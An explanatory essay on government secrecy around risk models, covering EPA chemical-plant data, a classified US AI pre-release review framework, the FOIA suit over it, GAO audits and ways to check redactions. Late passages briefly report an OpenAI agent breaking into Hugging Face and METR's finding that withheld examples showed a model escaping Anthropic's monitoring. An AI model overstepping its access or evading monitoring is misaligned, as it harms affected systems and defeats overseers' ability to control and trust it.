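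In February 2026 the EPA proposed that plants no longer have to answer requests for the information, which would be available through the tool instead. The tool would no longer have a map, and users could search only by county or plant name. The Heritage Foundation argued in a comment that too much transparency can help terrorists and hostile states choose targets. Chernila and Pacenza answered the same security argument by saying that if a release would be catastrophic enough to attract terrorists, it would also be catastrophic enough for neighbours to need to know about it. That is a good argument for telling neighbours about their local plant, but it doesn't justify giving everyone a searchable national list.

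The EPA also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently. It had warned in 2022 that withholding this information could violate the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to post certain records requested three or more times. In August 2026, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), still described the rule as a proposal.

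The scenarios stayed in the reading rooms throughout. The EPA's proposal misstates the visitor limit as 10 plants a year, when the regulation allows 10 a month. If the agency that runs the system can make this mistake, visitors may not know what they are entitled to see either.

### Use, misuse and cost

Few people seem to use the restricted system. The EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection* reports that none of the state and local agencies the EPA asked had recorded a reading-room visit. Local agencies don't have to keep such records, so some may have had unrecorded visitors. In an earlier renewal, the EPA noted that slightly fewer state and local agencies were requesting the scenarios.

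Low use doesn't prove low demand. The EPA itself says that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the communities at risk. Residents can also ask their local emergency planning committee, but about a third of these committees were inactive or of unknown status in a 2023 survey. Congress also ordered a read-only public database in 1999, but the EPA is apparently not running one, since in 2026 it mentioned only reading rooms and voluntary disclosure by companies as ways for the public to see the scenarios.

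There is no good evidence of misuse. The EPA is not aware of any new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to crime, and it cites a study that found no terrorist attack on North American process plants since the 1970s. This doesn't show that the secrecy was unnecessary, because the full scenarios were never online, or that it worked, because there were also no such attacks in the two decades before the 1999 act.

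The benefit of wider access is just as hard to measure. Reported plant accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, before the online tool existed. When a refinery exploded in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, Chernila and Pacenza complained that the tool's removal had left residents and emergency workers without essential information. They don't show that the response suffered, and the fire service was entitled to request the full plan from the EPA. Their complaint is more convincing for residents, who could not have visited a reading room during the emergency.

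The EPA estimated that the 2024 rule's information-sharing requirements would cost plants $12.8 million a year, which Chernila and Pacenza calculate as an average of $1,112 across all plants. This estimate does not include the cost of the reading rooms.

### Drawbacks of restricted access

Clearances exclude many people who could find mistakes in a risk model. American agencies normally clear only citizens, and only for government-sponsored work. Jackson and colleagues report that experts who understand both a specialist field and AI development are already rare, so a citizenship rule could leave very few. An agency can sometimes give a foreign expert limited access for one project. It can also copy the chemical system, which uses identity checks, approvals and penalties instead of clearances. If the agency puts the classified parts of its model in a separate addendum, reviewers of the rest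 won't need a clearance.

Vetting also takes time, often months. If an outside review would persuade the government to adopt Policy A, each month of waiting costs about $3.3 million in lost net benefit. Agencies can grant a temporary clearance after a quicker check, while the full investigation continues. Because that check may miss something, a temporary clearance is better suited to reviewing one scenario than to browsing a whole collection. An agency could also clear a panel of reviewers before it needs them. No such preparation was made for the bird flu papers, and nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the full text in time.

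Some experts will prefer not to see the full version because they may then be unable to argue about it in public. Holders of US clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement that binds them for life, and some must submit drafts to the government before publication. An expert who already knew about an attack route from public sources may also struggle to prove that they didn't learn it from the secret model.

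Secure research rooms are a partial answer. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in such rooms and publish their results, which it checks before anything leaves the room. A reviewer of the invented example could similarly publish a finding that the agency's estimate of the loss is at least 50% too low, without naming the step responsible. The agency would have to agree beforehand on which details are secret and how quickly it will check each draft, so that it could not delay criticism by calling it sensitive.

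An agency can also answer questions without showing anyone the model, as the EPA's address checker does. Outsiders could propose a policy, and the agency would run it through the full version and report the result. Some answers would be safe to give. For example, reporting that a new checkpoint that stops 30% of otherwise successful attacks would cut the loss by 30% reveals nothing about the other steps. But an exact answer about a rule that would hold the third chance at 0.08 would reveal the hidden 0.1, as the consultation on Policy B would. For such questions, the agency could give only a broad range, such as a fall of between 10% and 40%.

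A similar checker for software would be riskier than the address checker. A hospital could use it to learn whether a secret scenario depends on a flaw in its software, but an attacker could enter one product after another until the answer was yes. With 1,000 possible products and no limit on questions, a computer could find the vulnerable one almost at once. With a limit of 10 questions a month, one person might need more than eight years, but the agency would have to check identities to enforce the limit. Only home addresses are harmless enough to check anonymously, and even those answers reveal a little about the hidden distances.

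Early access could also be worth a lot of money. Anyone who knew in October about the weaknesses in cryptography could have sold bitcoin before its price collapsed. An investor who saw the full version of a risk model might sell shares in a company with an unrepaired flaw. The agency can make people with access promise not to trade on what they learn, but it may be unable to tell whether someone sold because of secret information or a good guess. It is safer to give investors only what the public receives at the same time.

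Insurers are a harder case because they need some of the withheld numbers to set prices. Their contracts could forbid them to share the numbers with the staff who manage their investments. The agency should offer the same terms to every insurer willing to sign, because if only one insurer knew how often attacks succeed, it could undercut its competitors on the safest customers and leave them with the riskier ones.

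## How outsiders can check what has been withheld

Outsiders can't tell from a blank space in a redacted risk model whether it covers a dangerous detail, an embarrassing mistake or an estimate that nobody ever made. The officials who know are usually the ones who made the redaction.

The worry is old. In 1948 an American bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, arguing that it would reveal military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. In 2000 a victim's daughter came across a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and revealed very little about the secret equipment. The families went back to court and lost, partly because judges thought the report might still have revealed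 something about the bomber to an enemy in the 1950s.

Erwin Griswold, who had argued in 1971 that newspapers should not publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, complained in 1989 of "massive overclassification" and admitted that he had seen no harm come from their publication. One case can't show how often governments overclassify, but the record of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior US officials who hear appeals against classification, is somewhat better evidence. Since 1996 the panel has overturned, wholly or partly, most of the decisions it has reviewed. People tend to appeal the decisions that look weakest, and information becomes less sensitive with age, so the error rate across all classified documents is probably lower.

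### A secret procedure for reviewing AI models

The clearest recent dispute of this kind in AI is about a review procedure rather than a risk model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Selected "trusted partners" would also get early access. As far as outsiders know, the framework sets out who does what during a review. It doesn't describe how a hazard could lead to harm or estimate how likely that harm is, so it should be easier to publish than an attack scenario.

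The order classified both the tests of models' cyber capabilities and the threshold that determines which models the government reviews, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It left the framework unclassified but did not require anyone to publish it. On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework was complete but declined to describe it. The official added that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

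Officials presented the framework to invited companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that they did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Even participating companies are therefore working from memory, and if one later disagrees with the government about what the framework requires, only the government can check the text.

Leaks have made some of the contents public. According to the sources behind Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company limits its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses the model.

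The government has shown it can apply pressure, although it calls the arrangement voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. The bureau lifted its restrictions on June 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), which recounts these events for a federal court, notes that the bureau had not previously used its export-control powers to control access to a model.

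### The arguments for and against secrecy

The White House has not publicly given its reasons. It did not respond when a reporter asked for them, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. But the exemptions the government later cited against Protect Democracy point to three arguments: known criteria are easy to evade, companies share more in confidence, and officials must be able to give candid advice.

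The evasion argument is sound for the tests, as the earlier example of the hacking exercises showed. It fits the framework poorly, because the companies best placed to game the framework have already read it, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commenting on a draft. Secrecy may keep something from foreign developers, but they would most want the tests and the threshold, which are classified separately. One of Axios's sources paraphrased the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean," so there may also be little to evade.

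Export controls offer a precedent: for decades the US government has published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a processor, while keeping its assessment methods classified. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, recommends the same approach for AI. She concedes that developers can get around the most obvious published number, the computing power used in training, by using more efficient methods or adding capabilities after training. She therefore recommends using the number only as a first screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities.

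The argument for confidentiality is strongest for information that companies hand over. An AI company would be reluctant to supply a list of its customers if it expected the government to publish it. But the government can protect that information and still publish its rules for doing so. The order called for the framework to include rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which a company would want to read before submitting an unreleased model. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms left out of the briefing may not volunteer because they don't know enough about what they would be volunteering for. Secrecy could therefore reduce the information the government receives.

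Candour is a good reason to protect a draft, because officials who expect to read their half-formed objections in a newspaper may stop writing them down. A finished framework, however, should no longer contain those objections.

The critics disagree about how strictly AI should be regulated. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears heavy regulation, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime." Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarian government, is more worried about favouritism. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's view that the government has retaliated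 against AI companies before and should not expect blind trust.

None of these critics has shown that officials used the framework to favour or punish anyone, and they could hardly do so without seeing it. There is better evidence that secrecy lets mistakes persist. In September Axios learned that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that an advanced model causes before its release. An OpenAI agent had recently caused such an incident by breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside experts might well have noticed the gap if they had read a draft, but they learned of it only because someone talked to a reporter.

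De Mooy's position is the most convincing. She accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified. She objects to hiding which categories of capability trigger a review, how long a review can last and what a company can do if it disagrees with the result. Publishing that information would not help anyone carry out an attack.

### What the lawsuit has uncovered

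Protect Democracy requested the framework on August 7 from four federal bodies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The request also covered Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software flaws. The group sued on September 1.

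In mid-September, the science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the text greyed out. Readers could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussion.

The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still refused to produce the key documents. In an October 30 letter, ONCD responded on behalf of all four bodies that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. The letter came with a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The table follows the summary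 in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

| Withheld records | Pages | Date | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished framework | 7 | July 31 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (deliberation and privilege) |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3, 4 (company information) |

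Although ONCD released no text, this list is more informative than the 132 pages. The government had cleared trusted partners by June 25, five weeks before the date on the finished framework, so it was choosing who got early access before settling the rules. The only record it offered on its legal authority is a draft executive order dated nine days before Trump signed the final one. Nothing on the list is described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. The terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them, but Protect Democracy can now put a specific question to the court.

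The descriptions also let outsiders test the exemptions. Exemption 1 requires proper classification, yet the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The exemption claim and the remark could both be right if the framework quotes the classified threshold, but that would justify withholding only the threshold, not seven whole pages. Officials could also have classified the framework after the request arrived, but the rules allow this only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official. ONCD predicted "grave damage" to national security, which matches neither the Secret level ("serious damage") nor Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). The wording may be loose, but if the framework is Top Secret, everyone who saw it at the August meeting should have held a clearance.

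ONCD's use of Exemption 3 also looks doubtful. ONCD relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which mainly protects technical signs of an attack and defensive measures when companies share them with the government. A framework that officials wrote themselves is not obviously either.

Under Exemption 5, the government claims the presidential communications privilege as well as the usual protection for deliberation. The presidential privilege is broader and can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. U.S. Department of State* (2013), a federal judge ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid because the White House had circulated it well beyond the president's advisers as a policy to carry out. Protect Democracy could make a similar argument about a framework that officials showed to private companies.

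The government has a much stronger case on the 28 messages. It maintains that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which are the kind of commercial information that Exemption 4 is meant to protect. That argument covers the names but would not cover the criteria for choosing the partners, which De Mooy considers the least examined part of the process. She puts the number of approved organisations at roughly 100.

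### What a judge can and cannot do

A judge could settle much of this by reading the seven-page framework in private, as the Freedom of Information Act allows. Judges sometimes question national security claims. In another dispute, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. That case required the same kind of scepticism, although it was not about releasing documents.

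But courts are slow. Protect Democracy asked the judge to set a deadline of September 30, when the 2015 act was due to expire and Congress would have to decide whether to renew the protections on which Gold Eagle depends. It cited earlier cases in which judges had ordered agencies to hurry, including one in 2006 over the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping and another over the 2020 census. Those orders helped requesters get an answer in time, but an agency can meet a deadline by listing the exemptions it claims. Protect Democracy received its list a month after the deadline it had requested. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions as of November 6.

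Few people have the time or money to challenge a redaction under the Freedom of Information Act. Marshall's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes reporters who have given up on the act for any story with a shorter deadline than a book. A court also decides only whether an exemption applies. If a judge found that an agency had properly classified a risk model, the public would still not know whether the model was any good.

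### What auditors found in unpublished risk assessments

Auditors can check what has been withheld. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to assess how AI could endanger each sector. Nine agencies submitted 17 assessments to the Department of Homeland Security by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, read all 17 and published its findings in December 2024.

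It checked each assessment for six things that it considered essential.

| What a sound assessment should do | How many of the 17 did it fully |
|---|---|
| Document its method | 15 |
| Identify how the sector uses AI | 17 |
| Identify the risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 |
| Match those measures to the risks | 0 |

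Only one assessment gave any likelihoods. The others had no equivalent of the 20 attempts or the 0.01 chance of success in the invented example, so nobody could have used them to calculate an expected annual loss or rank Policy A above Policy B. Agencies recommended safeguards without having worked out which risks were largest.

The assessments lacked most of the numbers a reader would want, though an outsider who knew only that they existed might have imagined detailed estimates too dangerous to publish. Such gaps are a different problem from hiding an error, and a requester can't easily discover these gaps under freedom-of-information law, because an agency has no duty to list the estimates it never made.

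The auditors did not assume bad faith, since agencies had been given only 90 days and the DHS guidance had not asked for everything on the GAO's list. In August 2024 the department issued a better template, though the template still did not fully cover likelihood. The department accepted the GAO's recommendation to fix the remaining gaps. An audit can therefore improve a secret document without making it public. It is unclear how much changed in this case, because President Trump revoked the 2023 order a month after the report came out.

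Because the assessments might contain sensitive information, the GAO did not identify the agencies or sectors behind particular findings. A water company could learn that federal assessments were weak in general, but not whether its own sector had the one that included likelihoods. The GAO also checked only whether each element was present, which is a low bar because a risk model could have a number for every step and still be badly wrong.

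An auditor also depends on the government for permission to publish, as the Pentagon's blocking of the GAO's F-35 report showed.

### A reviewer who saw the withheld examples

In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning an AI system acting on goals its developers did not intend. For its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

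METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That last finding is the most useful for judging redactions. Readers of the public version would have overestimated one of the safeguards, and they couldn't have corrected the mistake however carefully they read. Anthropic didn't necessarily withhold the examples to create that impression. An account of how a model escaped notice could also help someone else avoid detection, so the redaction may have been justified even though it was misleading.

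The GAO reported whether certain parts of a document existed. METR went further and told readers which way the withheld material should move their opinion. A reviewer of the invented example could do the same by reporting that the AI company's confidential test results support a value nearer 0.3 than 0.2 for the second probability. Readers would then know to expect a loss of about $150 million instead of $100 million, though they would have to take the reviewer's word for it.

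The organisation under review generally decides whom to let in and what to show them, which weakens the check. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. METR described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", which suggests that it felt little pressure to be lenient, but a government could choose a more timid reviewer. Congress or a court could reduce the problem by choosing the reviewer instead.

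### Comparing one agency's redactions with another's

Outsiders can sometimes check a redaction without anyone's permission by comparing it with another agency's release of the same document or a similar one. In the 2025 case in which a judge criticised the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for boilerplate, one of the disputed records was a 2021 letter to intelligence chiefs from Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, parts of which the office had withheld. According to the Department of Justice, the Central Intelligence Agency had already published its own redacted version of the letter, and the office linked to that version in its Vaughn index.

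A reader who has two agencies' redacted versions of the same text can look for sentences that one agency withheld as dangerous and the other released. A difference shows that the decision was a matter of judgement, though not which agency was right, and it gives the requester a narrow question to ask. If the versions match, the reader learns much less, because both agencies may be following the same overcautious rule.

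Outsiders can make the same comparison between countries. If an American official argued that publishing even a likelihood band such as 5–25% would help an attacker, they would have to explain why Britain can publish one in its risk register. They might reasonably answer that a country with fewer weak points can safely be more open about them, or that attackers may be able to combine a second release with the first to learn something the first didn't reveal alone.

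Comparing releases from different agencies is the easiest check, but it works only where one agency has been more open than another. It can also discourage openness, because an agency whose releases are used to challenge a stricter one may be asked to adopt the stricter standard. A favourable comparison may not win a lawsuit either, because US courts generally don't treat one agency's disclosure as binding on another.

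### Duties that would make redactions easier to check

A government could build much of this checking into the public version. California's SB 53 already requires AI developers to describe and justify their redactions, and the Vaughn index shows that a government can describe secret records one by one when a lawsuit forces it to. Applied to the invented example, a list of redactions might look like this:

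| Withheld part | Reason | When the secrecy ends | Would it change the published conclusions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detail of the third step | Would help an attacker | When the owner fixes the problem, with a review every 90 days | Yes |
| Number of attempts a year | Could expose a source | Review after two years | No |
| Test results behind the second chance | An AI company supplied them in confidence | When the company publishes them | No |

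**An agency can give a reason for each redaction.** The reason has to be specific enough for outsiders to dispute. "National security" is too vague, but if the reason is that a number "could expose a source", outsiders can ask whether public reports give the same number. The objection, as with California's clause, is that the reason can itself be a clue, in this case that the third step has a weakness worth hiding. The agency could give the full reason to a judge or an auditor and publish a vaguer one, as long as it says it has done so.

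An expiry date on a redaction keeps a precaution from becoming permanent, but the date can be too early or too late, and officials who are unsure will choose a distant one or renew it automatically. Tying expiry to an event, such as a repair, is more accurate, but then attackers can infer from the continuing redaction that the repair has not happened. Officials can avoid this by reviewing redactions regularly without publishing their reasons, but then the public learns less.

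**A statement of whether the withheld part changes the conclusion** would do the most to prevent the kind of misunderstanding that METR found. Suppose the public version reports that Policies A and B are both worth buying, but the full version shows that repairing the hidden flaw would cut the third chance from 0.1 to 0.02. The expected annual loss would fall to 20 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.02 × $500 million = $20 million. Policy A would then only break even, and Policy B would lose $1 million a year. An honest agency has to answer "yes" in the first row, because the detail that most needs hiding could make both policies pointless.

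The agency would be assessing its own work, and officials who withheld a mistake are unlikely to admit that it matters. The answer also reveals information, because a "yes" beside the third step suggests that the risk depends heavily on one weakness. An outside reviewer could instead give one answer for the whole document, without linking it to a row.

The GAO's audit suggests that an agency could publish a list of what its model contains. The agency would state, for example, that it has estimated the likelihood of 12 of its 17 scenarios and that outside experts have reviewed four. Redactions could then no longer make an incomplete model look thorough. Agencies will object that attackers could look for the scenarios nobody has studied, which is a good reason to publish totals without naming the sectors, as the GAO did.

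**An outside check of a random sample.** A large risk model might have 200 redactions, too many for a busy judge to review, but an outside reviewer with a security clearance could check a random sample. If 40 redactions were unjustified, checking 10 would give about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 were unjustified, the chance would fall to about 41%, and the reviewer would need to check 30 to raise it to about 81%. Sampling can therefore expose habitual overcaution, but it would probably miss a single redaction that hides a scandal. Giving one cleared reviewer access would add very little to the risk of a leak.

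De Mooy proposes yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. With only a handful of models reviewed each year, readers could often tell which company had trouble in review, though they would probably find out anyway when its product was late.

She also warns that agencies can treat a transparency duty without consequences as optional. If an agency fails to report, she would have it notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would return the whole programme to Congress for a new decision. But ending a safety review because of missing paperwork could leave the public less safe. A milder penalty would end the secrecy of the overdue item unless a senior official renews it in writing, with a reason that a judge can read.
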